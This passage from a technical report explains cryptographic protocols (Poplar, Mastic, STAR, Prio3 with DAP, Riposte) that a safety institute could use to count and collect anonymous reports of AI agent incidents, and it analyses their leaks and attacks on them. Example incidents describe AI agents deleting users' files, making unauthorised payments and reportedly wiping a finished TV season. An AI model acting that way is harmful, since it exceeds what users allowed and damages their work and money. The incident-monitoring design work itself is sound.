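The aggregators then use a short joint calculation to test whether z² − z* is zero. If the keys mark only prefix *j* with a 1, then z is r_j and z* is r_j², so the test succeeds. If the keys mark both *j* and *k* with a 1, the result is 2r_j r_k, and if they put 1,000 at *j*, it is 999,000 r_j². Both results are almost never zero. In Poplar's implementation, a bad pair of keys passes with a probability of about 2⁻⁶². A row of zeros also has to pass, because honest reporters produce such rows once the aggregators have dropped their prefixes. Null reports, which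 have zeros along the whole path, therefore pass too.

A malicious aggregator could tamper with the test to learn about a reporter. Suppose aggregator 1 suspects that Ana's string begins with prefix *j*. It subtracts 2r_j from its share of z. If the guess is right, z changes from r_j to −r_j, which has the same square, and Ana's report still passes. Otherwise, the report fails. To prevent this, reporters also send shares of all their values multiplied by a secret random number κ, and the aggregators check that the two versions match. Tampering then adds an unknown multiple of κ to the result, so the report fails whether or not the guess was right.

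A reporter could also cheat by marking many strings and hoping that just one of them comes up, because the aggregators examine only the prefixes that are still in the search. The two keys share their correction words, and Boneh and colleagues prove that, because of this sharing, nobody can feasibly find keys that add up to exactly 1 at two known strings, as long as the generator behaves like a truly random function. The aggregators only have to confirm that they received the same correction words.

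None of these checks can stop someone who controls as many reporters as the threshold requires from putting an invented failure on the list.

### The experiment

Boneh and colleagues tested Poplar with one 32-core server in California and another in Virginia. They simulated 400,000 reporters, each with a 256-bit string, long enough for a domain name of about 40 characters. The threshold for a heavy hitter was 0.1% of reporters, or 400. The servers took 54 minutes to find the heavy hitters and exchanged less than 70 kilobytes per reporter. Checking the keys took about 86% of the time. Since the work is easy to divide, they estimate that 20 machines on each side could handle ten million reporters in just over an hour.

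That is fast enough for a weekly or even daily count of incidents. The simulated strings came from only 10,000 possible values, some much more common than others. Real incident data might include many more strings that occur only once, but the search drops most of these after a few bits.

### What the aggregators learn besides the list

The aggregators see every count in the search, including those below the threshold. In the four-bit example, they learn that one string begins with 00 and another with 11. They also learn that two reporters hold 1000 and one holds 1001, although neither string reached the threshold. They learned the rare string 1001 because it shares its first three bits with 1000, and the two strings together had enough holders to keep the search going. Poplar therefore does not guarantee that a string with a single holder stays hidden. Boneh and colleagues say only that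 the protocol does not often expose rare strings.

The aggregators still don't learn who holds which string, since they see only sums over all reporters. A malicious aggregator can learn more by publishing false sums. If it adds 2 to the count for 00 and for each longer prefix on the way to 0011, the honest aggregator will keep following that branch. The malicious one then subtracts the 2 and finds that exactly one reporter holds 0011. It can investigate a few strings of its choice this way. The honest aggregator limits the damage by stopping when more prefixes survive than the number of reporters allows.

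A malicious aggregator can also pretend that it never received certain reports. By excluding nearly everyone's, it could make a count cover only one person's report, unless the honest aggregator notices how many reports are missing and aborts. Adding noise for differential privacy helps against both attacks. In Poplar, the noise is on the order of 1/ε, regardless of how many people take part.

### Weights and breakdowns in Mastic

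Poplar can only count the reporters who hold a string, so each reporter contributes 1 or nothing. *Mastic* (Mouris, Patton and colleagues, 2025) lets each reporter attach a hidden weight to the string. The weight can be a number, such as hours of work lost, or a short row of numbers with a 1 at one entry. For any prefix, the aggregators get the total weight of the strings that begin with it, and keep the prefixes whose total is high enough.

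Larger weights give dishonest reporters more to exploit, so Mastic makes three checks:

- **Weight.** The reporter attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the aggregators that the weight is in the permitted range without revealing it.
- **One position.** Both aggregators compute a short code for each node. If their codes match, at most one prefix of that length has a non-zero weight.
- **Path.** The weight at each prefix must equal the sum of the weights at its two extensions.

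The path check alone would let a reporter with a permitted weight of 1 give 1,001 to one extension and −1,000 to the other, because the two still add up to 1. The check on positions prevents this.

For both checks below the root, the aggregators only have to compare hashes (short fingerprints of data), which takes one round of messages per level instead of Poplar's two. On the same pair of servers, Mastic was almost ten times as fast as Poplar at finding ordinary heavy hitters. The saved rounds probably explain little of this, since 256 extra round trips take only 16 seconds with Poplar's delay of 62 milliseconds between coasts. Replacing the slow key check with hashing seems to matter much more. Davis, Mouris and colleagues (2025), in *The Mastic VDAF*, proposed Mastic to an internet standards group as a drop-in replacement for Poplar, but the draft has since expired.

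Network error logging, in which browsers report failed connections, is close to what an incident counter would need. Each browser reports the domain it tried to reach, as a 256-bit string, and the outcome, as a row of 30 numbers with a single 1. The position of the 1 shows whether the connection succeeded or which of 29 types of error occurred. The same format would suit AI agents, with the string identifying the tool or website the agent was using and the row showing whether the task ended normally, with deleted files, with an unauthorised payment and so on. Normal results would serve as null reports and also give the institute the number of uses, which it needs to calculate a rate.

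With a million reporters, Mouris and colleagues got the overall totals for each type of error in 10.4 seconds, because those are available at the top of the tree. Finding the affected domains took 44 minutes. An institute could therefore see almost immediately that deletions had doubled, and learn within an hour which tool was involved.

One proposal is to rank domains by the ratio of errors to successes, so that popular sites don't drown out small ones. This would be dangerous for rare incidents, because a string with one failure and no successes has the highest possible ratio. The search would follow that string to its full length and expose a single reporter. A rate-based search therefore needs a minimum count as well. The timed experiment in fact used a count, with a threshold of 1% of reporters.

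Mastic can also break down totals by attribute, such as the model version and the user's country. It puts these attributes into the hidden string, since sending them openly next to the shares would shrink each person's anonymity set to the users with the same version in the same country. The aggregators decide later which attributes to evaluate, so they can count incidents with a model version that did not exist when the reporting software was written.

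The alternative is to share one long table with separate entries for every attribute. Mouris and colleagues calculate that for 1,024 attributes with 100 entries each, a reporter would upload 1.6 megabytes with Prio, which uses ordinary secret sharing, and 53 kilobytes with Mastic. Mastic was also 1.5 to 2 times as fast for the aggregators, taking about nine minutes for ten attributes and a million reporters. Prio was faster for totals without a breakdown by attribute.

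### STAR opens a value once enough people have sent it

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, wanted to let users report broken websites. According to *Counting with STAR* (Sahib, 2023), the company rejected Prio and Poplar as too slow or expensive, complicated to deploy, and bad at limiting the damage if the servers collude. *STAR* (Davidson, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the system Brave developed instead.

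STAR encrypts each report with a key that depends on the report's content. Everyone who reports the same string gets the same key, and each report contains one share of it. The key stays hidden until the threshold number of shares has arrived. With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. A single point is consistent with any crossing height, so it takes two to find the key. Higher thresholds use curves that need more points.

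A report takes four steps:

1. The reporter scrambles the string and sends it to a *randomness server*, which applies a secret function and returns the result. The server can't read the string, but identical strings always lead to identical results.
2. From this result, the reporter derives the key, a share of the key and a tag.
3. The reporter encrypts the string, with any attached data, and sends it with the share and the tag to a single aggregation server.
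4. The aggregation server groups reports by tag. When a group reaches the threshold, the server reconstructs the key and opens every report in the group.

The aggregation server works alone, so it avoids the joint computation that slows Poplar down. For 100,000 reporters and a threshold of 0.1%, it took 0.467 seconds, while Poplar took 828 seconds. The total cost was less than five cents, compared with $1.12 for Poplar. The server processed a million reports in 20 seconds.

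STAR's randomness server and aggregation server must not collude, but unlike Poplar's two aggregators, they don't have to communicate or compute anything together. It should therefore be easier to find an outside organisation to run the randomness server, which is the smaller role. Reports must also go through a proxy that removes the sender's address, because the aggregation server would otherwise know who sent each report it opens. Collusion does less damage than in Poplar, where two colluding aggregators can read every string. Colluding servers in STAR can compute the tag for any string they guess and look for matches, so they can learn only strings that are predictable enough to guess.

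Predictable strings are a weakness even without collusion. The aggregation server can pose as a reporter and ask the randomness server about every string on a list of guesses. Frequent key changes and request limits make this harder. But if incident strings combine 64 known tools with 64 known errors, 4,096 requests cover them all. Sahib lists country codes among the data Brave decided not to collect with STAR. An institute should not use STAR for ordinary incident codes either.

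Tags also reveal the size of every group, including those below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues compare this with Poplar's leak using an example where people report their country of birth. Suppose five say "United States of America", four say "United Kingdom" and three say "United Arab Emirates", and the threshold is four. Poplar's aggregators learn that 12 answers begin with "United" and can work out the three hidden answers, while STAR's server learns only that there is an unlabelled group of three.

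Several later systems reduce this leak. *POPSTAR* (Li, Navot and Tessaro, 2024) wraps each report in layers that open one at a time as more reporters share a prefix of a scrambled version of the string. Processing a million reports takes about seven times as long as in STAR. *Nebula* (Shamsabadi, Snyder and colleagues, 2024), Brave's successor to STAR, adds dummy reports to obscure the sizes of the unopened groups. It also has each reporter decide at random whether to take part, so it discards some genuine reports of rare failures. In *MDSS-STAR*, Eldridge, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider both STAR and POPSTAR insecure if the aggregation server colludes with reporters, and offer a version that protects against this.

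Unlike Poplar, STAR lets each reporter attach their own data, such as a short log or a written complaint, which stays sealed until enough people report the same string. The threshold applies only to the string, so once it is met, every attachment sent with that string becomes readable, including any that contain the sender's name.

### The first report of a new failure

A threshold hides the earliest reports of a new failure. This is a serious objection to using heavy hitters for safety, because the first report is often more useful than the next thousand. Poplar's experiment would have missed a failure reported by 399 people, and Mastic's, with a threshold of 1% of a million reporters, would have missed one reported by 9,999.

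Those thresholds suited browser statistics, but an institute could choose a much lower one. The aggregators' workload can grow in inverse proportion to the threshold, so lowering it from 400 to 20 could turn Poplar's 54 minutes into 18 hours on the same machines. For a threshold of one, Boneh and colleagues recommend using a mix-net instead of the search, with two servers shuffling and decrypting all the strings. The institute could then read every string without being told who sent it, but a string that describes a unique event may still identify its sender.

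Another option is to collect reports for longer. Suppose a failure affects two users in a million each week and the threshold is 20. Separate weekly searches would practically never find it. If the aggregators kept the keys and searched all of them together, the failure would cross the threshold after about ten weeks. But repeated searches over overlapping groups are risky, because if a string drops off the list when one reporter leaves, anyone who knows who left can tell what that person reported. To prevent this, the aggregators would have to add noise, and with a low threshold the noise could hide the failure again.

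A prefix can reach the threshold before any full string does. In the four-bit example, prefix 10 reached it with three reports, although no single failure starting with 10 did. If the first bits of the string identify the tool, the institute learns that something is going wrong with that tool before it learns what. The order of the fields therefore matters, and hashing the whole string would remove this early warning.

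Poplar's keys also let the aggregators count particular strings directly, without a threshold and without telling reporters which strings they are. Boneh and colleagues suggest this for counting browsers that malware has redirected to suspicious homepages. Direct counting could be the best use of the method for new incidents. If one person describes a new failure to the institute, under their own name or in confidence, the institute can work out the matching string and the aggregators can look for it in the keys they already hold. Within minutes, the institute could know whether there was one case or 300. The honest aggregator would have to refuse queries aimed at a single person, because even a count of one would reveal information about that person.

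This still depends on somebody reporting the incident. The agent that reportedly wiped a finished TV season did so at only one production company, so any threshold above one would have kept that case hidden. For a single catastrophic event, the institute needs a separate channel where it can read one person's report.

### One event in different words

Poplar, Mastic and STAR all require strings to match exactly. If Ana writes "The agent deleted my files" and Chloe writes "Claude wiped my folder", they have reported two different strings. In the standard encoding of English text, T is 01010100 and C is 01000011, so the strings first differ at the fourth bit. A thousand people could report the same failure, each in different words, and none of their strings would be a heavy hitter.

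Software can cause this problem too. An error message that includes the deleted file's path will differ on every computer, and it may contain the user's name. Boneh and colleagues mention searching for clusters of similar strings, such as neighbouring map locations, but leave it to future work. Finding sentences with similar meanings would be even harder.

The reporting software therefore has to produce the string from fixed fields, such as the tool, the action and the error code, and leave out anything specific to the user. The method can find a combination of tool, action and error that nobody expected, or a new tool whose name was on no list, but not a failure that none of the fields record. For example, an agent that gave its user bad legal advice would produce no error code, so the software would have nothing to report.

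## Firefox and Divvi Up: secret-shared counting in production

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a counting problem much like the safety institute's. Some websites don't work properly in Firefox, and its engineers want to know how many people visit a page with a known fault. But under the rules in Mozilla's *Data Collection*, a guide for Firefox developers, even Mozilla should not be able to learn which sites a person visits. According to Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023), Firefox therefore reported page-load times without naming the site, so engineers could not see when a particular site had become slow overnight.

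Mozilla chose Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017. Prio combines additive secret sharing with a proof that each hidden value is in the allowed range. Its current version, Prio3, belongs to a class of schemes called *verifiable distributed aggregation functions* (VDAFs). The *Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (DAP) defines the messages that carry the shares from the browser to the aggregators and the totals to the collector.

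### From the browser to the total

Suppose Ana's browser has to report whether she visited the faulty page this week, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. DAP has exactly two aggregators, a *Leader* that coordinates the work and a *Helper* that assists. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, specify the following steps:

1. The browser splits the value into two shares, along with a proof that the value is allowed. For a single count, the Leader's share takes 48 bytes. The Helper's share is a 32-byte seed from which it can generate its numbers.
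2. The browser fetches a public key from each aggregator and encrypts each share so that only the right aggregator can read it. It sends both encrypted shares to the Leader, with a random report ID and a rounded timestamp.
3. The Leader forwards the Helper's share. Each aggregator decrypts its own share, and the two exchange a few numbers to check the proof. They discard the report if the check fails.
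4. Each aggregator adds its share to a running total for the *batch*, the group of reports that the collector will receive as one result. It remembers the report ID so that nobody can submit the same report twice.
5. The collector asks for the batch. If it contains enough reports, each aggregator encrypts its total for the collector, which decrypts the two totals and adds them.

The aggregators release each batch only once and refuse reports that arrive for it later. Otherwise the collector could learn the contents of a late report by subtracting the total before it arrived from the total after.

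Mozilla runs one of Firefox's two aggregators, and Divvi Up runs the other (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Divvi Up is a service of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Both aggregators send their totals to Mozilla, so Mozilla is both an aggregator and the collector. Firefox users have to trust only ISRG to keep its shares to itself.

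### Proving that a hidden number is 0 or 1

The aggregators must check that Ana's browser has not hidden 1,000 in its shares. Barnes and colleagues use the fact that x² = x only if x is 0 or 1, which also holds for remainders when the modulus is prime. Computing x² from shares is difficult because if the Leader holds a and the Helper holds b, then x² = (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and neither can compute 2ab alone.

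The browser therefore does the multiplication itself and hides the result in a polynomial. Here is an example with the small prime 101 as the modulus. Ana's value is x = 1. Her browser chooses two straight lines that both have height x at t = 1 and start from random heights at t = 0, in this case 20 and 7:

A(t) = 20 − 19t

B(t) = 7 − 6t

It then multiplies them, keeping remainders modulo 101:

P(t) = A(t) × B(t) = 39 + 50t + 13t²

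Since both lines have height x at t = 1, P(1) is x². The browser splits six numbers into shares: x, the two starting heights and the three coefficients of P.

The aggregators check that P(1) − x is 0, which means that x² = x. A dishonest browser could pass this test by sending a false P, so they also pick a random point t that the browser could not predict and check that A(t) × B(t) = P(t). Each aggregator can compute its share of all these values by itself. With t = 3, for example, the Leader's share of A(3) is 55 + 3 × (37 − 55) = 1.

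| | Leader's share | Helper's share | Sum, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 37 | 65 | hidden (1) |
| A(0) | 55 | 66 | hidden (20) |
| B(0) | 90 | 18 | hidden (7) |
| Coefficients of P | 12, 71, 4 | 27, 80, 9 | hidden (39, 50, 13) |
| **P(1) − x** | 50 | 51 | **0** |
| **A(3)** | 1 | 63 | **64** |
| **B(3)** | 32 | 58 | **90** |
| **P(3)** | 59 | 45 | **3** |

The aggregators exchange only their shares of the last four rows. The first of these rows sums to 0, as required, and 64 × 90 = 5,760 leaves a remainder of 3, which matches P(3), so the report passes.

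If Ana's browser had hidden 50 instead, P(1) would have been 2,500, which is 76 modulo 101, and the first test would have given 26. To pass that test, the browser would need a false P with P(1) = 50. A false P of this kind would match the true one at no more than two points. Prio3 uses a prime just below 2⁶⁴ for single counts, so the chance that the random point is one of those two is about one in nine quintillion.

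The aggregators learn nothing else about x from the exchange. The first sum is 0 for every valid report. A(3) and B(3) depend on the random starting heights, so they are equally likely to take any value whether x is 0 or 1, and P(3) is their product. The random point must not be 1, because the lines would reveal x there. It must also be unpredictable to reporters, so the aggregators derive it from a key they keep secret. The real scheme replaces the fixed points 0 and 1 in this example with others that make long proofs faster to compute.

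For a list of incident codes, the aggregators need to check that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. A separate proof for each entry would be long. The browser instead proves that

r(x₁² − x₁) + r²(x₂² − x₂) + r³(x₃² − x₃) + …

is zero for a random r. If any entry is wrong, the sum is almost certainly not zero. Because the entries have to add up to exactly 1, a row containing only zeros would fail, so a null report needs an entry of its own, such as "no incident". Another variant of Prio3 accepts rows with any number of 1s up to a limit, including none. It would suit an incident in which an agent deleted files and also made an unauthorised payment.

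Davis, Patton and colleagues (2023), in a security analysis also titled *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, proved that Prio3 meets its goals with minor changes to the draft of the time. Prio3 protects Ana's privacy if at least one aggregator is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if both are. Either aggregator can change its own sum by any amount before passing it on, without being detected.

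The risk that a server operator will change the totals matters more for AI incidents than for Firefox. Mozilla would only mislead itself by changing its totals, but an AI developer that ran one of the servers would have an obvious reason to lower its incident count. The company whose incidents are being counted should probably run neither server.

### Why short lists don't need function secret sharing

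Under the VDAF draft, a Leader's share for 50 incident codes is about 1.3 kilobytes, including the proof, so DPF keys would save only about a kilobyte per report.

Communication between the aggregators matters more. Checking a report takes one round of messages in Prio3 and two in Poplar, which searches by prefix for strings that weren't listed in advance. Davis, Patton and colleagues consider the extra round significant in practice, because two organisations have to complete it for every report.

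DAP also lets the aggregators use each report only once, but Poplar's search reuses the same reports for each prefix length. Geoghegan and colleagues allow a deployment to relax this rule if the scheme stays secure, and recommend that every party explicitly agree to the change. In 2023, Pitman expected Divvi Up to begin testing Poplar soon, to find commonly reported web addresses. Almost three years later, *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) described the running service as specialising in sums, counts and histograms. An institute that wants to discover unlisted types of incident should therefore expect more engineering work than one that starts from a fixed list.

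### How much the service handles

Jones and Geoghegan reported in July 2026 that Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with bursts above 450 million in a single week, or about 740 a second on average. Preparing a report takes a browser less than a millisecond, even on a phone. ISRG's aggregator software, Janus, is open source and runs on ordinary cloud servers.

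Before that, ISRG had used Prio in a service built to show public health authorities how well exposure notification apps were working during the Covid-19 pandemic. ISRG began building the service in the summer of 2020 and had processed over 12 billion metrics by the time it renamed the service Divvi Up.

If a million users of an AI assistant each sent a weekly report, they would add less than a quarter of one percent to Divvi Up's load in one of its busiest weeks, so it evidently has enough capacity. Jones and Geoghegan think the hardest part has always been finding an independent organisation to run the second server, a role Divvi Up is meant to fill. They advise new users to start with a single counter, such as "how many users hit error X today". The institute's question has the same form, with an incident code in place of "error X".

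The specifications were still drafts in late 2026. Version 20 of DAP is dated 21 October 2026. Its working group had reached consensus, but the draft's status page still listed issues to resolve, almost three years after the original target date of December 2023. Version 22 of the VDAF draft is dated 14 August 2026. It is meant to become an informational document that the DAP standard will rely on. An institute could build on both drafts now, as Mozilla has, but new versions of DAP often change the message format, so the reporting software and both servers would have to be updated together.

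### The Leader sees who is calling

Ana's browser has to connect to the Leader, which sees its internet address. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that the aggregators, or someone watching the network in front of the Leader, could use metadata like this to work out who is submitting reports. Regular null reports from every browser make that metadata much less useful.

The browser must fetch a public key from each aggregator before it can encrypt anything, so the Helper receives requests directly from browsers even though their shares reach it through the Leader. If incident-reporting software fetched the keys only when something had gone wrong, the Helper could use those requests to identify the people with incidents. The software should fetch the keys on a fixed schedule or conceal these requests as well.

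*Oblivious HTTP* is an internet standard for hiding the address. The device encrypts its request so that only the destination server can read it, then sends it to a *relay* run by someone else. The relay sees the device's address but forwards the request without it. Mozilla chose Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other sites, to run its relay. In a DAP system, the Leader would receive Ana's encrypted shares from the relay and see only the relay's address.

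This still exposes some information about the sender. The relay's operator can still see that Ana sent something, which is a problem if only people with incidents send reports. The operator could also collude with the Leader to match her address to her report, so it is another organisation that has to stay independent. The timestamp may also help narrow down the sender, so DAP rounds it to an interval that the operators choose. Reports can also carry optional fields, visible to both aggregators, that may describe the sender's device.

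Oblivious HTTP can also work without secret sharing. Mozilla uses it alone where the contents of a message do not identify anyone, and uses DAP where they might. If an institute collected only one of 50 common codes per report, Oblivious HTTP would probably be enough, and much simpler. The institute would see individual codes without addresses. The case for DAP is stronger if each report also contains the model version, country and tool. Mozilla warns that several harmless values can together be unique to one user, and with Oblivious HTTP alone the institute would see that combination.

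### Fake reporters and hand-picked batches

Prio3's checks don't stop a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many reporters. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a height survey that accepts values from 80 to 250 centimetres. An attacker can't report 400 centimetres but can send any number of false reports within that range.

A Sybil attack can also expose an honest reporter. Suppose that the aggregators release a total only for batches of at least 1,000 reports. The Leader discards everyone's reports except Ana's and adds 999 of its own, all with the value 0, so the total equals Ana's answer. The Helper receives 1,000 well-formed reports and has no reason to reject the batch. The Leader must see the total to learn Ana's answer, so the danger is greatest when one organisation is both Leader and collector. An institute that ran its own aggregator could avoid this combination by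 taking the role of Helper.

The Leader may not need fake reports. DAP can form batches in two ways. In one, the collector requests all reports from a given period. In the other, the Leader chooses which reports go together, so it could fill a batch with reports from a single device. A device that reported every hour would supply 1,000 reports in six weeks. Batches by period are therefore safer for incident counts, although a dishonest Leader could still leave reports out.

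Geoghegan and colleagues don't recommend a particular minimum batch size, since the right size depends on the data and on how much noise the aggregators add. They advise participants to refuse a task whose minimum is too small. The Leader can't secretly give the Helper a lower minimum, because the browser ties its encrypted shares to the settings it was given, and a Helper with different settings can't decrypt its share.

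However, the minimum applies to the number of reports, not incidents. If a million devices report and only one had a deletion, the batch passes any reasonable minimum and the collector reads a total of 1. Anyone who knows about Ana's deletion can then guess that she reported it. Hiding her report requires differential privacy, which is optional in DAP. Each aggregator adds random noise to its total before sending it to the collector. An honest Helper's noise protects Ana even if the Leader adds none.

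### Admitting real users without knowing them

DAP leaves authentication optional because requiring people to log in would give the aggregators a list of names, which the system was meant to avoid, and would exclude people without accounts. Requiring logins and limiting how often each person can report would help defend against fake reporters. It would also let the aggregators check that a batch comes from enough different people.

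One compromise is to let the relay check accounts before it forwards reports. The relay can already identify its users but can't read their reports. The aggregators would then have to trust the relay not to invent users.

Anonymous tokens let the aggregators check for themselves that a report comes from a genuine user. An *issuer*, such as the login server of an AI assistant, gives each genuine user a limited number of tokens, and the user later attaches one to a report. The aggregators can verify that the issuer signed the token, but nobody, including the issuer, can tell which user received it.

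One way to achieve this is a *blind signature*. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo N, gives back the original number. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ana's device picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ modulo N.
2. The issuer checks Ana's account and raises what it received to the power d. The result equals mᵈ × r.
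3. The device divides by r, which leaves the signature mᵈ.
4. When Ana reports, an aggregator raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is m.

With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, let m be 5 and r be 2. The device sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33. The device divides by 2 to get the signature 14, and 14³ is 5 modulo 33, as required. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and without knowing r it can't connect them to 5 or 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a hash of the token.

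The aggregators must also record used tokens, or someone could submit any number of reports with the same one. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest using Privacy Pass, an existing standard for such tokens, and putting the token in an optional field of the report so that both aggregators can check it. Their draft had not yet registered any optional fields, so an institute would have to define this one or wait for someone else to do so.

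Tokens reduce the conflict between admitting only genuine users and not knowing who they are, but don't resolve it. Someone with a hundred free accounts still gets a hundred times as many tokens. The issuer knows who asked for a token, so devices should collect them routinely and not just after an incident. They should also wait before using them, since a report that arrives seconds after the issuer signed a token is easy to match to whoever requested it. The issuer can also sign as many tokens as it likes, so if it is also the Leader, it can give valid tokens to its own 999 fake reporters, and the tokens won't help the Helper detect them. The issuer therefore has to be independent of the Leader too.

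### Copies that someone could decrypt later

The Leader receives the Helper's share as well as its own. The Helper's share is encrypted, and Geoghegan and colleagues state that the Leader can neither see nor modify it. This is true as long as the encryption holds. But if the Leader keeps the upload and someone breaks the encryption years later, the Leader could read the report from that one message, without the Helper's cooperation. Someone who stole the stored uploads could also read the reports by breaking the encryption on both shares.

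Geoghegan and colleagues do not discuss later decryption in their security section, so this risk is an inference from the upload format. The risk is more than remote because the encryption method that every standard DAP system must support relies on X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. The secret sharing does not depend on X25519, so the encryption in transit is the weaker part.

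Several measures would help:

- **Newer encryption.** Each aggregator's public key comes with the names of the algorithms to use, so an institute could require a method designed to resist quantum computers.
- **Deletion.** DAP does not require the aggregators to keep complete reports after adding them up. They can keep just the running totals and the report IDs. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the Leader has deleted the rest.
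- **Hidden addresses.** If Ana's report came through a relay, decrypting it reveals a value but not her address.

The browser could instead send the Helper's share directly to the Helper. The Leader would then never hold both shares, but both aggregators would see Ana's address unless she used a relay for each. Someone who recorded both connections could still decrypt them later. A leak after fifteen years would hardly matter for most Firefox measurements, but it might matter for an employee who reported their own company.

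### When both operators have to comply

Geoghegan and colleagues recommend that the two aggregators avoid common dependencies, which could bring their shares together by accident. For example, if both operators stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider, that provider could reconstruct every report.

A court could also force the operators to cooperate. Jones and Geoghegan mention subpoenas as a risk of collecting raw data on a central server. Splitting the data helps if only one operator receives an order. The Helper would have only random-looking numbers to hand over. The Leader would also have its connection log, which might show who took part but not what they reported.

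The DAP draft's security section doesn't cover court orders to both operators, so what follows is again inference. With both sets of shares, a court could reconstruct every report the operators still had. It might not need the Helper's shares, because the Leader's stored uploads and the Helper's private key would be enough. Mozilla and ISRG are both based in the United States, so the same legal system can reach them.

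Mozilla argued in 2023 that ISRG and Fastly had staked their reputations on running these services honestly, and would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked them to cheat. This is convincing for requests from Mozilla, but concern for reputation gives little protection against a court order, which an organisation can obey without losing its reputation and may not be allowed to disclose.

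The best protection is to delete the data needed to reconstruct reports. If the Leader deletes each upload after adding it, and the Helper regularly destroys its old private keys, the operators can't reveal reports from March under an order served in December. An order could still require both operators to keep future reports. This would be harder if the operators were in different countries, because courts in both would have to act. A reporter who needs protection from a government that can compel both operators should not rely on secret sharing alone.

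Mozilla does not extend these guarantees to everything that Firefox users send. When someone reports a broken website, or agrees to send a crash report with a copy of the browser's memory, Mozilla receives the report itself, which may include web addresses. For these reports, Mozilla relies on the user's consent instead of cryptography.

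## Riposte, Express and complaint tallies: sending the words of a report

Mozilla's engineers read reports of broken websites because they can't learn what is broken from a count. A safety institute that has counted 300 file deletions has the same problem, so it needs some of the reporters to describe what happened. Those reporters can stay anonymous if nobody can tell which of them wrote which text.

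### Writing into a random row

*Riposte* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and Mazières, 2015) describes an anonymous bulletin board that uses distributed point functions (DPFs) almost as a histogram does, except that the reporter picks the position α at random and the value β is the message itself, encoded as a number. In the earlier example with eight incident codes, Ana's keys put a 1 at code 5. To write 42 into row 5 instead, she would only have to change the final correction from 11 to 52.

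The two aggregators process the keys as they would for a histogram. At the end of a fixed period, or round, they combine their tables and publish the result. Everyone can then read the 42 in row 5, but neither aggregator knows who put it there.

Riposte uses an older DPF whose keys grow with the square root of the table's size. For a million rows of 1 kilobyte each, a key takes 263 kilobytes, compared with 1 gigabyte for a share of the full table. The tree construction would need about 1.4 kilobytes, most of it for the message.

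The aggregators can delete each key once they have added it to the table. An attacker who seized both aggregators just before the end of a round would therefore get all the messages but could not tell who sent them. This protection also requires connections that keep past traffic secret even if the servers' own keys leak later.

### When two reports land in the same row

Reporters choose their rows without consulting each other, so two of them may choose the same one. The row then contains the sum of their messages, which is unreadable. With *m* writers and *n* rows, the expected share of messages that survive is approximately

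1 − m/n + ½(m/n)².

For 95% of messages to survive, the table needs about 19.5 rows per writer, or roughly 20,000 rows for 1,024 writers. Writers have to resend the other 5% in a later round.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues shrink the table by having each reporter write both the message and its square. Suppose Ana writes 7 and 49, and Chloe writes 3 and 9 into the same row. The row then contains 10 and 58. Twice the second number minus the square of the first is 116 − 100 = 16, which is the square of the difference between the two messages. The messages therefore add up to 10 and differ by 4, so they can be recovered as 7 and 3.

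The table now needs only 2.7 rows per writer. The rows are twice as long, but for 1,024 writers the table takes less than a third of the original space. Writing higher powers as well makes it possible to separate three or more messages.

### Stopping people who overwrite the table

As with a histogram, a single pair of unrelated keys would ruin the whole table. Riposte uses a third server, the auditor, to prevent this. Each aggregator derives a list from its key, and if the pair of keys is valid, the two lists differ in exactly one place. The aggregators disguise the entries, rotate both lists by the same secret amount and send them to the auditor. The auditor can check that there is exactly one difference, but the rotation hides its original position. Each accepted request can therefore change only one row.

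An empty message would fail this check, because some of the lists would then be identical. A null report in Riposte therefore can't be a zero, though it can in a count. The device instead writes random characters into the first row, which readers ignore.

With the auditor, reporters must also trust that no two of the three servers collude. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022) contrasts this with Dissent, an older system that needs only one honest server but makes senders upload the whole message length to every server. Another version of Riposte tolerates collusion among all but one of its servers, but it is far too slow for this purpose. With eight servers and a table of only 1,024 rows, it processed one request every 3.44 seconds, even without the check for malformed requests.

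### How many people fit in a round

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues measured the three-server version on four-core machines with 160-byte rows, each long enough for a tweet. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million participants.

| Rows | Requests per second | Time for a million participants |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 751.5 | 22 minutes |
| 65,536 | 32.8 | 8.5 hours |
| 1,048,576 | 2.86 | 4 days |

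In a longer test with 65,536 rows, the servers processed 2,895,216 requests in 32 hours. At that test's average speed, a round with a million participants would take 11 hours. About 3,000 of them could write messages with a collision rate below 5%, while the rest sent null reports.

An incident report usually needs more than 160 bytes. The speed depends on the total size of the table, so 40,960 rows of 4,096 bytes also allow 2.86 requests per second. Each row holds about 700 words, and the table has room for about 2,100 writers without the collision trick. At that speed, the servers could handle 1.7 million participants in a weekly round. Three modest machines from 2015 could therefore have handled written reports for an AI assistant with a million users, as long as few of them had something to write in any given week.

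### Why the others have to take part

If the aggregators published the table after every request, the author of a new message would be whoever had connected last, so they have to wait until many people have sent something. A reporter's anonymity set consists of the honest participants in the same round, and their names are not secret. In a round of ten people, an employer could punish all ten. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues call this the "punish-them-all" attack, and it becomes impractical with a million participants.

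Few people have an incident to report in any round, so most of the anonymity set has to come from null reports. These all go to the first row, so the table needs space only for actual messages, although the aggregators still have to process every request.

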